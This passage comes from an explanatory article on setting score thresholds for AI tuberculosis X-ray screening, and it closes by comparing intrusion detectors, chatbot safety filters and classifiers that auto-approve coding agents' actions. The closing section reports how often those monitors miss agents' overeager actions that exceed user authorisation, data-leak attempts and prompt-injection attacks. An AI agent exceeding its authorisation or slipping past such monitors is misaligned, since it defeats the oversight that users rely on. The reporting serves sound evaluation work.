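| Past tuberculosis | 0.76 | 38 | 61 |
| Without HIV | 0.86 | 9 | 25 |
| With HIV | 0.87 | 29 | 29 |

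Women and men have the same AUC, and both thresholds are much lower for women, so most of the difference is a shift in scores. People who have had tuberculosis need higher thresholds, but their AUC is far lower and the gap between the two thresholds grows from 5 points to 23, so a new threshold would help them only a little.

Tuberculosis scars the lungs, and the scars remain after the infection has gone. They can look like active disease on an X-ray, so people who have recovered get high scores from the software. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* compared the scores of three products with PET–CT scans, which show how active the tissue is as well as its structure. Scores were higher than normal both in people whose scans suggested active tuberculosis and in those whose scans suggested inactive disease.

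In South Africa, qXR's specificity at a threshold of 0.5 was 87% in people who had never had tuberculosis and 37% in people who had. Raising the threshold for people with previous tuberculosis would not have been safe, because sensitivity was already only 87%. Reaching 90% sensitivity required lowering the threshold to 0.34, which reduced specificity to 33%.

This could make the software look better in one country than in another even if it performed equally well on each kind of person in both. Suppose 14% of the people without active tuberculosis have had it before, which is the share among all participants in Uganda. With the South African figures for qXR, overall specificity would be 80%. At the South African share of 32%, it would be 71%.

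Scars probably explain much of the effect of age as well, since older people have had more time to acquire them. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024) found that a Google model in Zambia did worse in people aged 40 to 65 than in younger adults. The difference shrank when the analysis included only people without HIV or past tuberculosis.

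HIV can cause the opposite problem by making active tuberculosis harder to see. Much of the damage visible on an X-ray comes from the immune system's response to the bacteria. When HIV has weakened that response, a patient may have few bacteria in the sputum and an X-ray that looks unusual for tuberculosis or even normal. Lowering the software's threshold enough to catch these patients also flags many people without tuberculosis.

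The evidence on HIV is less consistent than the evidence on scars. In the 2022 pooled analysis, CAD4TB and qXR were about 13 percentage points less sensitive in people with HIV, but Lunit's product was not. Qin and colleagues found generally lower AUCs in people with HIV, though no difference was statistically significant and only 65 of their patients had both HIV and tuberculosis. Nzimande and colleagues found no loss, and in their data people without HIV needed the lower threshold to reach 90% sensitivity.

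One possible explanation is that "people with HIV" is too broad a group. In the seven-country study, a quarter of those with a measured CD4 count (a measure of one type of immune cell that HIV destroys) had counts below 194, which indicates severely weakened immunity, and another quarter had counts above 673, which is roughly normal. Two clinics with the same proportion of patients with HIV could therefore get quite different results, depending on how many of those patients are receiving effective treatment.

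The 2022 analysis recommends separate thresholds by HIV status and by smear status, meaning whether bacteria are visible in the sputum under a microscope. Thresholds by smear status are hard to apply, because a programme learns a person's smear status only after the sputum test that the software is meant to help avoid.

Radiologists are also less accurate with the same patients. In Zambia, ten radiologists had an average sensitivity of 83% in people without HIV and 66% in people with it, while the Google model's sensitivity fell from 90% to 82%. The radiologists' specificity also dropped substantially for people with past tuberculosis. This makes it less likely that the problem is specific to the software's training, and more likely that the X-rays lack some of the necessary information.

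If so, the remedy is another source of information. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort*, Crowder, Thangakunam and colleagues (2026) combined CAD4TB with Xpert HR, a blood test of the body's response to infection. At 90% sensitivity, the best combination was 79.6% specific, compared with about 74% for CAD4TB alone in the seven-country study. Better software may also help, since the AUC for people with past tuberculosis rose from 0.68 in version 6 of CAD4TB to 0.76 in version 7.

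### A tuberculosis model and an abnormality model side by side

A general notion of "abnormal" might transfer better than a detector for one disease. In the Zambian study, Kazemzadeh and colleagues ran both kinds of model on the same people. They recruited adults at three health facilities in Lusaka who had symptoms, lived with a tuberculosis patient or had just been diagnosed with HIV. They set the thresholds in advance, using 493 patients from a pilot phase. The general model was an updated version of the one Nabulsi and colleagues had trained on Indian X-rays.

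| | Tuberculosis model | Abnormality model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | Sputum tests | Majority of three radiologists |
| People analysed | 1,827 | 1,910 |
| Share counted as ill or abnormal | 11% | 29% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 97% |
| Specificity | 70% | 79% |

Kazemzadeh and colleagues report that the abnormality model's performance also changed less across subgroups than the tuberculosis model's, though in much the same way. For example, its specificity was lower in people with HIV and in those with past tuberculosis.

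This does not show that "abnormal" transfers better than "tuberculosis", because the two models were judged against different reference standards. Suppose someone with HIV has tuberculosis but a normal-looking X-ray, and both models clear it. This counts as a miss for the tuberculosis model, which is judged against the sputum test, but as a correct decision for the abnormality model, because radiologists would call the X-ray normal. If both models flag an old scar in a healthy person, the tuberculosis model is wrong, but the abnormality model may well be right. The patients who are hardest for the tuberculosis model are therefore much easier for the abnormality model, even if both models give them the same scores.

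An experienced radiologist reviewed 24 disagreements, and the findings fit this explanation. The X-rays of patients the tuberculosis model had missed mostly looked normal, with mild scarring or small calcified spots.

Two of the study's three facilities shared an X-ray machine with a defect that left a faint repeating grid on the images. People can easily ignore such a pattern, but it may not have occurred in the models' training data. Both models still did fairly well overall. The researchers could not measure whether the grid had hurt the models' performance, because the third facility had only ten tuberculosis patients.

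A fairer comparison would judge both models against the sputum tests. The abnormality model would then probably lose much of its advantage in people with old scars, since it is supposed to flag scars. Kazemzadeh and colleagues plan to release the images, the test results and both models' predictions, so other researchers could check this.

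## How tuberculosis programmes set and reset the threshold

A tuberculosis programme that buys CAD software must choose the score at which a person is sent for a sputum test. WHO has advised programmes since 2021 to set this threshold locally. Its experts had seen the same software at the same threshold give very different sensitivity and specificity in different places, and WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* says they could not pool the results across products or studies.

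The advice has changed little since then. WHO (2025) still recommends CAD for people aged 15 and over, though only conditionally. In the same period it had newer products independently assessed and approved six, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*. In *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at WHO, summarise the current guidance. A programme should set a target for sensitivity, choose a threshold from local data, confirm it in a short study of routine patients, and check it again after any substantial software update.

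### The full calibration study

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* is a 2021 toolkit for choosing the threshold. Its main study design has five steps.

1. The programme defines one setting and one kind of patient. Hospital patients with a cough and villagers invited for screening need separate studies.
2. Staff enrol everyone there who is eligible for screening, one after another.
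3. Each person has a chest X-ray, which the software scores, and gives one or two sputum samples whatever the score.
4. Staff upload the scores and sputum results to an online tool, which calculates the sensitivity, the specificity, the number of missed cases and the cost of sputum tests at every possible threshold.
5. The programme picks a threshold whose misses and costs it can accept.

The options at the last step can differ widely in cost and in the number of cases missed. In the toolkit's invented example, a prison system using a threshold of 10 would miss 14 of about 3,000 cases and spend $1.8 million on sputum tests. Raising the threshold to 99 would cut the cost to $63,000 but miss 93% of cases.

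The sample size depends on how precisely the programme wants to know the sensitivity. If Se is the expected sensitivity and the estimate should be within five percentage points, the number of people with tuberculosis needed is

n = 1.96² × Se(1 − Se) / 0.05²,

which is 138 for a sensitivity of 90%. The programme does not know in advance who these 138 people are, so it has to test everyone until it has found them. The table uses WHO's sample sizes and its price of $13 per sputum test. The durations assume one site that does ten tests a day, 20 days a month.

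| People with tuberculosis | People to enrol | Cost of sputum tests | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27,600 | $358,800 | 11.5 years |
| 2% | 6,900 | $89,700 | 2.9 years |
| 5% | 2,760 | $35,880 | 14 months |
| 10% | 1,380 | $17,940 | 7 months |
| 20% | 690 | $8,970 | 3.5 months |

A clinic for people with symptoms can do this, but a programme that screens whole communities often can't. WHO warns that the design may be impractical where fewer than 1% of people have tuberculosis.

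A cheaper design takes 138 people known to have tuberculosis and 138 known not to have it, from existing records if possible. But because of the spectrum effect, a threshold that catches 90% of the patients a clinic has already diagnosed may catch a much smaller share of people with undiagnosed tuberculosis in the community. WHO therefore suggests using cases from a recent community survey when the software is meant for community screening.

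A programme that wants one threshold for people with HIV and another for everyone else has more work to do, because it needs the full number of cases in each group.

### From "set and forget" to a full study

Many programmes will never run such a study. The Stop TB Partnership's training module, *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, describes four strategies, each needing more data and skill than the last.

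| Strategy | How the programme chooses the threshold | Local sputum results needed |
|---|---|---|
| Set and forget | Takes it from the manufacturer, a published study or earlier experience, and keeps it | None |
| Reactive adjustment | Moves it in small steps when something goes wrong, such as too few positive sputum tests | Those from routine work |
| Iterative calibration | Sets a numerical target and re-analyses its data in rounds until it reaches the target | From everyone, or only from people above the threshold |
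| Full calibration study | Follows the WHO toolkit | From everyone |

The Partnership accepts "set and forget" as a practical compromise for programmes without resources. The approach's main assumption is that the software will perform the same in the new population as in the old one, which the Partnership considers unlikely.

A less obvious weakness of reactive adjustment is that it tends to push the threshold up. A programme quickly notices when most of its sputum tests come back negative, because it pays for every test. It rarely notices the people with tuberculosis whom the software cleared, because they were not tested. Iterative calibration has the same weakness if the programme tests only people above the threshold.

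Programmes that buy CAD through the Partnership's procurement service can also get a one-off calibration from the manufacturer. Delft Imaging, for example, analyses up to 200 local X-rays, 100 from people with tuberculosis and 100 "normal" ones. By WHO's formula, 100 cases are enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points, nearly as precise as the full study. But if "normal" means healthy-looking lungs, the sample leaves out people with old scars, whose X-rays cause many of the false alarms. The programme would then need more sputum tests than the calibration suggested.

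### South Africa: from 60 to 25

A threshold borrowed from earlier studies can be badly wrong for a new population, as a survey in rural KwaZulu-Natal shows. Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, used version 5 of CAD4TB in mobile health camps. They began with a threshold of 60 because earlier studies, mostly of clinic patients, had found it more than 80% sensitive. People who scored at least 60 or had symptoms gave sputum.

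The team piloted this on 1,090 people, and a radiologist later read every X-ray without seeing the scores. Only 54 of the 198 X-rays that the radiologist called abnormal had scored 60 or more. Staff had to visit people at home to collect the sputum they should have given at the camp. The team then lowered the threshold to 25, which caught 85% of the abnormal X-rays.

This pilot measured agreement with a radiologist, not sensitivity for tuberculosis. In the whole survey, 1% of people had tuberculosis, so we would expect about 11 cases among the pilot's 1,090 people, far too few to set a threshold. The WHO design would have needed 13,800 people, more than the 9,914 the survey X-rayed in its first year.

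The low threshold did find more disease. The survey confirmed tuberculosis in 99 people, about a third of whom had scored below 60. The radiologist had called the lungs of 19 of them normal, and 15 of those 19 had no symptoms. A programme that relied on symptoms and the radiologist would have missed those 15 people.

It was also expensive, since the camps asked 60% of participants for sputum. A threshold of 39 would have matched the radiologist's sensitivity of about 81% while selecting 28% of participants. Fehr and colleagues expect public health programmes to prefer a threshold near this one because of cost, and recommend lower thresholds for research. The same software could therefore reasonably have two thresholds in the same villages, one for public health programmes and a lower one for research.

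### Manila: 25, 28, 32

In Tondo, a very crowded district of Manila, Médecins Sans Frontières uses a truck fitted with an X-ray machine to screen people for tuberculosis. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project chose a threshold for version 7 of CAD4TB without a full study.

Before the software arrived, radiologists on the truck had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test. The team ran the software on the same 641 X-rays and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would have referred as many people as the radiologists had. The team chose 25 to be cautious.

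Carnimeo and colleagues hoped that matching the radiologists' referral rate would also match their sensitivity, but it fixes only how many people get a test, not which ones. Suppose 30 of the 641 people had tuberculosis. The radiologists' 224 referrals might include 27 of them, while the software's 224 might include 22 or 29. If the radiologists referred too many or too few people, the software does too. The method's advantages are that it needs no sputum results and gave the staff a familiar workload.

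The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from the truck, which screened up to 87 people a day, so the project could refer at most about 35% of them. In the first two weeks, the software referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%. The team then raised the threshold score to 28, which would have referred 29 of the same 88 people. A difference of four people is poor evidence about the long-run referral rate, but the rate then stayed between 32% and 34% for almost eight months.

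By July 2023 the team had enough sputum results to examine scores near the threshold. Only 7 of the 473 people tested with scores of 28 to 31 had tuberculosis. Raising the threshold to 32 would have avoided 402 of 2,218 tests and missed 7 of 340 cases. That is 57 fewer tests for each missed case, a saving of about $750 at WHO's price. The team judged this acceptable and raised the threshold. It rejected the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60, which would have missed 88 of the 340 cases.

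| Threshold | People screened | Referred by the software | Sputum tests positive | Cases per 100 people screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 37.5% | 6% | 2.3 |
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 15% | 4.9 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 17% | 4.2 |

The project reports 633 cases among 14,739 people screened in all, although the three rows add up to only 13,740 people.

After the last change, cases per person screened fell by about 14%, compared with the 2% fall predicted from earlier data. The difference may be due to chance, the truck may have visited neighbourhoods with less tuberculosis, or the higher threshold may have missed more cases than expected. The number of cases found is not enough to tell these explanations apart, because it depends on both how many people are ill and how many of them the software catches.

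The project also expanded its testing capacity by buying two more machines for sputum tests and hiring technicians to run them. It wanted fast results because many residents move for work, and a patient who has left before the result arrives may go untreated. Pooled sputum testing, which WHO recently endorsed in the second edition of its diagnosis guideline, could similarly let a poor programme afford a lower threshold with no change in the software or the patients.

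### Misses that nobody tests for

In all these projects, the software's score helped decide who got a sputum test. This causes verification bias, which arises when the test under evaluation affects whose true status is confirmed. People below the threshold seldom have a sputum test. Untested people who have tuberculosis aren't counted as misses, so sensitivity looks too high. Most healthy people below the threshold aren't counted as correct negatives either, which makes specificity look too low.

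The South African survey shows both effects. Of its 9,914 people, 4,976 had a sputum result, and another 3,772 were not tested because they scored below 25 and had no symptoms. Of the 99 confirmed cases, 95 scored at least 25, an apparent sensitivity of 96%. If three in 1,000 of the 3,772 untested people had tuberculosis, there would be 11 more cases and the sensitivity would be 86%. The radiologist's reported specificity was 67% among people with a sputum result, but it would be about 80% if the calculation included everyone and the untested people were healthy.

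For Manila, Carnimeo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32. Raising the threshold can never raise the sensitivity within one group of people, so these figures must come from different groups or contain an error. They also cover only people who had a test, so they give little information about the thousands who scored lower and had no symptoms.

Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people around Kampala, Uganda, with qXR. They started at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, then lowered it to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later, because they had spare testing capacity and wanted the data for research. They found 382 people with a positive sputum test, 55 of whom had scored between 0.1 and 0.5. If they had kept the default threshold, they would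 not have tested these 55 people or known that they had missed them.

Even so, 83% of participants scored below 0.1 and had no sputum test. The researchers had to assume how many of them were ill.

| Assumed share with tuberculosis below a score of 0.1 | AUC | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 79.1% | 89.9% |
| 0.3% | 0.83 | 65.6% | 74.5% |

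Assuming that 0.1% of people with clear X-rays have tuberculosis implies about 44 undetected cases across everyone screened, while assuming 0.3% implies about 132. Under either assumption, specificity is about 95% at the higher threshold and 84% at the lower one. A threshold near 0.1 could meet WHO's minimum for a sensitive screening test (90% sensitivity and 60% specificity) under the 0.1% assumption, but it falls far short under the 0.3% assumption. Sung and colleagues prefer 0.1% because a separate Ugandan study, which gave everyone a sputum test, supports it. The 0.3% figure is the estimated rate for the whole country, and it is probably too high because people with clear X-rays should have a lower rate.

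Researchers have several ways to deal with the missing results, and each relies on a different assumption.

The most reliable way to measure how many cases a threshold misses is to test everyone, as the seven-country comparison did, or a random sample of those below the threshold. Hospitals can do the equivalent by re-reading cleared scans. Fehr and colleagues recommend that pilots test every participant. A random sample costs less, and its estimate is sound as long as the people who give sputum resemble those who don't. In Uganda, 3,000 tests among people scoring below 0.1 would cost about $39,000 at WHO's price. They would find three cases on average if the true rate were 0.1% and nine if it were 0.3%, enough to tell the two rates apart about nine times in ten. But some people cannot cough up sputum, including 1,112 in the South African survey. WHO now recommends tongue swabs for such people,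 which may reduce the number who go untested.

Multiple imputation fills in the missing results several times with plausible values, based on people whose results are known. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing implementation of artificial intelligence-informed digital X-ray screening for tuberculosis*, used it for people in the same project who scored at least 0.1 but had no test. The method assumes that untested people have the same risk as tested people with the same recorded characteristics, which may be wrong if, for example, the sickest people are more willing to give sputum. The project had no test results for people who scored below 0.1, so imputation could not help with this group, and the main analysis assumed that none of them had tuberculosis.

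Latent-class models treat a person's true status as unknown and infer it from the results of several imperfect tests. Sung and colleagues cite a community screening study that used such a model to correct for both missing sputum tests and errors in the tests themselves. The models need strong assumptions. Two yes-or-no tests sort people into four groups, which give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity. A third test gives seven proportions for seven unknowns, but only if the tests' errors are unrelated among people with the same true status. This is doubtful for tuberculosis, because people with early disease often have both few bacteria in their sputum and faint signs on their X-rays. If the tests miss the same people and the model treats their errors as independent, it will overestimate the tests' sensitivity.

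Verification bias also complicates comparisons between studies. Earlier evaluations of the same major version of qXR found a specificity of just under 50% to 62% at 90% sensitivity. Sung and colleagues attribute their much higher figure largely to counting the many healthy people other studies never tested. Part of the apparent variation between countries may therefore come from differences in who got a sputum test.

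### Separate thresholds for men and women

The Ugandan team also asked whether one threshold should apply to everyone in the same place. For each group, they looked for the score at which about 2% of people tested would be positive, or one case per 50 sputum tests, then did the same for 1%.

| Group | Threshold for 2% positive | Threshold for 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15 to 39 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
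| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Women aged 15 to 39 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 | 0.44 |

The four thresholds for 2% had a combined sensitivity of 76.9% and a specificity of 96.1%. A single threshold of 0.65 had the same specificity but a sensitivity of 75.0%. The four thresholds for 1% gained slightly less over a single threshold (85.1% against 83.5%), and that difference could easily be due to chance. Thresholds by age alone gave no consistent benefit.

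A gain of two percentage points would mean about eight more people diagnosed among the 52,835 screened. Setting thresholds by age and sex would take almost no extra work, since staff already record both, but the gain may not be real. The researchers chose the thresholds and measured the gain on the same people, and the p-value for the better result was 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 cutoff. The 2023 analysis, with 157 positive tests, found a much larger gain from separate thresholds for men and women, from 75.8% to 81.3%. In the larger dataset, separating by sex alone gained at most one point.

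The Ugandan thresholds are higher for women, whereas in the data from Lesotho and South Africa women needed a much lower threshold than men to reach 90% sensitivity. The two sets of thresholds have different aims. Giving each group the same chance of a positive test finds the most cases for a given number of tests, and it sets a higher threshold for women because fewer of them have tuberculosis. Setting thresholds for equal sensitivity instead makes a sick woman as likely to be found as a sick man. With Uganda's thresholds by sex alone, 0.52 for men and 0.81 for women, the software would have caught about 86% of the men with a positive test but only about 75% of the women. A programme has to choose between these aims, and collecting more local data will not settle that choice.

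### One threshold or many

A single threshold has more in its favour than WHO's advice might suggest. It costs nothing to set and is easy to explain to staff. According to the Stop TB Partnership, only the manufacturer can change the threshold in the software, so a programme that wants to adjust it frequently has to ask the manufacturer each time.

Local data can also mislead when the sample is small. Suppose a programme finds 30 people with tuberculosis and picks the threshold that catches 27 of them. The measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true sensitivity could be from 73% to 98%. With WHO's 138 cases, the range is still 84% to 94%. Using one CAD4TB threshold across all seven countries in the clinic study gave sensitivities between 80% and 95.5%. A programme whose patients resemble those in a good published study may therefore do no better with a small study of its own.

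A threshold borrowed from elsewhere can perform badly when the patients or the software version differ. In one South African sample, a threshold of 50 that had given 90% sensitivity elsewhere would have given 64%. Thirty local cases are enough to detect an error of that size, since software with a true sensitivity of 64% would catch 25 or more of them only about one time in 50. But those cases must include people who score below the threshold, so a programme has to test people whatever their score, about 300 where 10% have tuberculosis and 1,500 where 2% do.

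A sensible compromise is to start with the threshold from a study of the same software version in similar patients, test everyone for a while, and change the threshold only if the local results clearly differ from the study's. A small local sample is only good enough to detect large errors.

Software updates are a further difficulty, because a new version may come out before a long study is finished. In KwaZulu-Natal, version 6 of CAD4TB came out after the team had collected its data, and the threshold that matched the radiologist's sensitivity rose from 39 to about 47. Fehr and colleagues found the new threshold without recruiting anyone, by running version 6 on the stored X-rays of people whose sputum results they already had. WHO suggests asking participants in calibration studies to consent to this kind of reuse. Reuse makes an expensive local study more worthwhile, since programmes can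 reset the threshold with the same X-rays after each update for as long as the patients and machines stay much the same.

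## Clearing cases as harmless in other AI systems

Outside medicine, software also clears most cases by default. Network monitors let through ordinary traffic, safety filters let through ordinary chatbot messages, and approval systems let coding agents run ordinary commands. People look mainly at what the software flags, so a wrongly cleared case is as easy to miss as an abnormality on an unread X-ray. Sensitivity here means the share of dangerous cases, rather than abnormal scans, that the software flags.

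### Network intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network's traffic or log files and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates how accurate such a system would have to be at a small site. The site produces 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions, so the prevalence is 0.002%.

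Suppose the system detects every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000. On an average day it raises two true alarms and one false one. At one harmless event in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit these systems more than missed attacks do, because a security officer who keeps finding nothing will start to ignore the alarms.

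The same low prevalence makes cleared events look safe however bad the system is, which Axelsson calls "the base-rate fallacy in reverse". A system that never raised an alarm would have an NPV of 99.998%, with one intrusion in every 50,000 cleared events. A system that detected 70% of intrusions would have an NPV of 99.9994%, with about one in every 170,000. Re-reading a sample of cleared events would hardly distinguish the two systems.

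An anomaly in one computer network can also be harmless in another, as the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) points out. Sommer and Paxson argued in 2010 that even within one network, basic features such as the length of connections and the mix of applications vary widely over short periods. In *Impact of Benign Connectivity Variations on Intrusion Detection* (2026), harmless changes in how devices connected in an industrial 5G network raised the detectors' false alarm rates from 3.5–4.9% to 8.0–9.2%.

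Those errors were in the safe direction, but moving a detector to another network can cause dangerous ones. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) trained detectors on data from an Australian test network and ran them on data from a Canadian one. They used equal numbers of attacks and harmless connections from each network, so the prevalence of attacks could not explain any difference in results.

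Atif and Ali suspected that some features identified the network instead of the attack. One was time-to-live, a counter that indicates which operating system sent a packet and how far it has travelled. In the Australian data, different machines had generated the attacks and the harmless traffic, so a detector could separate the two by recognising the machine. The pneumonia model that recognised the hospital used the same kind of shortcut. They removed the suspect features in stages and retrained XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, each time. The F1 score in the table combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.

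| Features removed | F1 on the Australian network | Attacks missed on the Canadian network |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 0.997 | 97% |
| Time-to-live and packet lengths | 0.997 | 99% |
| These and three connection features | 0.997 | 13% |

The three versions performed almost identically at the original site, so a test there could not have shown which one was safe to use elsewhere. The last version still raised false alarms on 27% of harmless Canadian connections. Its 13% miss rate is probably an underestimate, because Atif and Ali chose that set of features for its results on the Canadian data.

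In the other direction, a detector trained on the Canadian data with the same features missed 96% of the Australian attacks. Most of the Canadian attacks produce heavy traffic, unlike most of the Australian ones, so the detector may have learned to equate attacks with high volume. Atif and Ali propose this explanation but have not tested it.

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, found an even worse failure on industrial networks. Their four small detectors each caught 95% of attacks on the network they were trained on. On one new network, they caught between 46% and 61%. On another, they caught between 67% and 98%, but only because they flagged almost everything. The published accuracies imply that the detectors cleared about 2% or less of the harmless traffic there. For three of the four, more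 than half of the traffic they cleared was attacks, although attacks made up only 7% of all traffic.

If the cases a detector clears are more dangerous than the ones it flags, a new threshold alone won't fix it. The recording format may explain part of the failure, because the second network's data lacked four of the 16 inputs and the researchers filled them with zeros. But the detectors had also relied on a shortcut. The feature that most influenced one of them appeared in 40.5% of attack traffic on the original network and in less than 0.5% on either new network.

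Retraining on labelled data from the first new network helped only some detectors. One detector's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64, but this took 14,805 local examples. Another did best with 2,961 examples and got worse with more, and a third never improved. Tuberculosis programmes usually need local data only to move a threshold, which takes far fewer cases.

In both studies, the types of attack changed along with the normal traffic, so neither can show which change did more harm. Much of the data also came from test networks, and networks in daily use may be more varied.

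### Safety filters on chatbot traffic

A safety filter is a separate model that scores a user's message or a chatbot's reply and blocks it if it seems harmful. Using a filter in a new language is roughly like using radiology software in a new hospital.

*UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested filters on policies and conversations designed for African languages. Every family of models scored highest in English, where the best reached an F1 of 98.6 out of 100. The paper calls the English results a "deceptive ceiling" because they overstate how well the filters work in languages with less training data.

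Filters can also fail by blocking too much. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises a message's "unsafe" score. A filter with this fault would block harmless messages in Hindi or Arabic, yet its sensitivity in those languages might look excellent. The developers designed their training data to remove the shortcut and measured wrongly blocked and wrongly cleared messages separately on an outside benchmark of about 29,000 examples in 17 languages.

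But both that benchmark and HaloGuard's multilingual training data were translated from English safety data. *CREST* (2025) likewise describes a filter trained on machine translations into 13 languages and meant to work in 100. Translated tests change the language but keep much of the original content, so they may miss slang, threats and harmless topics specific to another country.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. The study measured whether chatbots themselves refused harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence about separate filters that try to catch those requests. It also found that severe mistranslations, a problem with the test itself, produced some of the most extreme results.

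Running a large model on every message is expensive, so some filters have two stages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a design for Google's Gemini models in which the first stage is a probe, a small classifier that works on the main model's internal activity. Scores between two thresholds go to a more expensive language model, and the probe alone settles the rest. Widening the gap between the thresholds costs more but leaves fewer decisions to the probe. The researchers kept some kinds of traffic, including ordinary long conversations, out of training and threshold selection to test the filter on unfamiliar traffic.

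In such a design, the first stage limits the sensitivity of the whole system, because the second stage never receives what the first has cleared. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this limit in a related task, detecting attacks in website requests. A lightweight first stage passed the most suspicious 20% of requests to a more resource-intensive model called Jev. The researchers set Jev's threshold so that the whole system flagged about 5% of harmless requests, then tested it on a type of attack excluded from training.

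| First stage | Share of the new type of attack that the system flagged |
|---|---|
| None (Jev reads everything) | 99% |
| Rule set that had learned from no attack examples | 97% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 79% |
| Model based on short character or word sequences | 19% |

Jev could recognise nearly all of these attacks, so the two weakest systems failed mainly because their first stage had already cleared the attacks as harmless. The rule set flagged at least 89% of every type of attack kept out of training, but on recent real exploits the system that used it flagged only 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone. Running Jev on ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year, so a service has a reason to accept some loss in detection.

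### Automatic approval of coding agents' actions

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. It can delete the wrong files or send confidential data outside the company, so developers originally had it ask the user before taking risky actions. Users approve nearly all of these requests. Two companies now use a second model to approve or block actions instead, and both have published error rates.

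Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system with three tiers. The first always permits tools that only read or search, the second permits edits to files inside the project, and the third sends everything else to a two-stage classifier. A fast filter, set to block when in doubt, makes a yes-or-no decision. A slower stage then reconsiders only the actions the filter flagged.

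OpenAI's system for its Codex agent relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can edit certain folders but by default cannot use the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and blocked seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the blocks and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

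The table gives the published rates. "Overeager" actions are ones where the agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help.

| System | Dangerous actions wrongly approved | Harmless actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, fast filter only | 6.6% of real overeager actions; 1.8% of synthetic attempts to leak data | 8.5% |
| Claude Code auto mode, both stages | 17% of real overeager actions; 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data | 0.4% |
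| Codex Auto-review | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions | Up to 0.9% of actions leaving the sandbox |

In Claude Code, the second stage removes most of the unnecessary blocks but nearly triples the misses on real overeager actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The 0.9% for Codex is the share of requests that Auto-review blocked although users had approved them. Some of those approvals may have been careless, in which case the true rate of unnecessary blocks is below 0.9%.

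As with scans, the share of approved actions that are dangerous depends on prevalence. Suppose one in 1,000 actions that reach Claude Code's classifier is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about eight dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, and let two dangerous ones through.

Typical human review does no better than automated review at catching dangerous commands, though careful human review probably would. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the experiment may understate how careful users are with their own files.

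Anthropic also reports a test on attacks it had not seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the miss rate on the separate set also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, which would mean most of the improvement carried over to new attacks.

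A test of prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack the agent, is harder to interpret. None of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but these were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If repeats of a scenario tend to give the same result, as many as 4% of scenarios could be vulnerable. The same company's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attempts even without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier.

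Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test in which auto mode had a miss rate of 81%, far above Anthropic's 17%. The test used 128 ambiguous scenarios involving the management of software systems, and many of the risky actions were file edits that the system permits without using the classifier. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic measured the classifier and the independent test measured the whole system on cases chosen to be difficult. Neither rate is an estimate of how often auto mode misses risky actions in ordinary work.

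### Five conditions that make radiology easier

Radiology has several advantages that help a hospital find out whether its software still works. The other three systems have only some of them.

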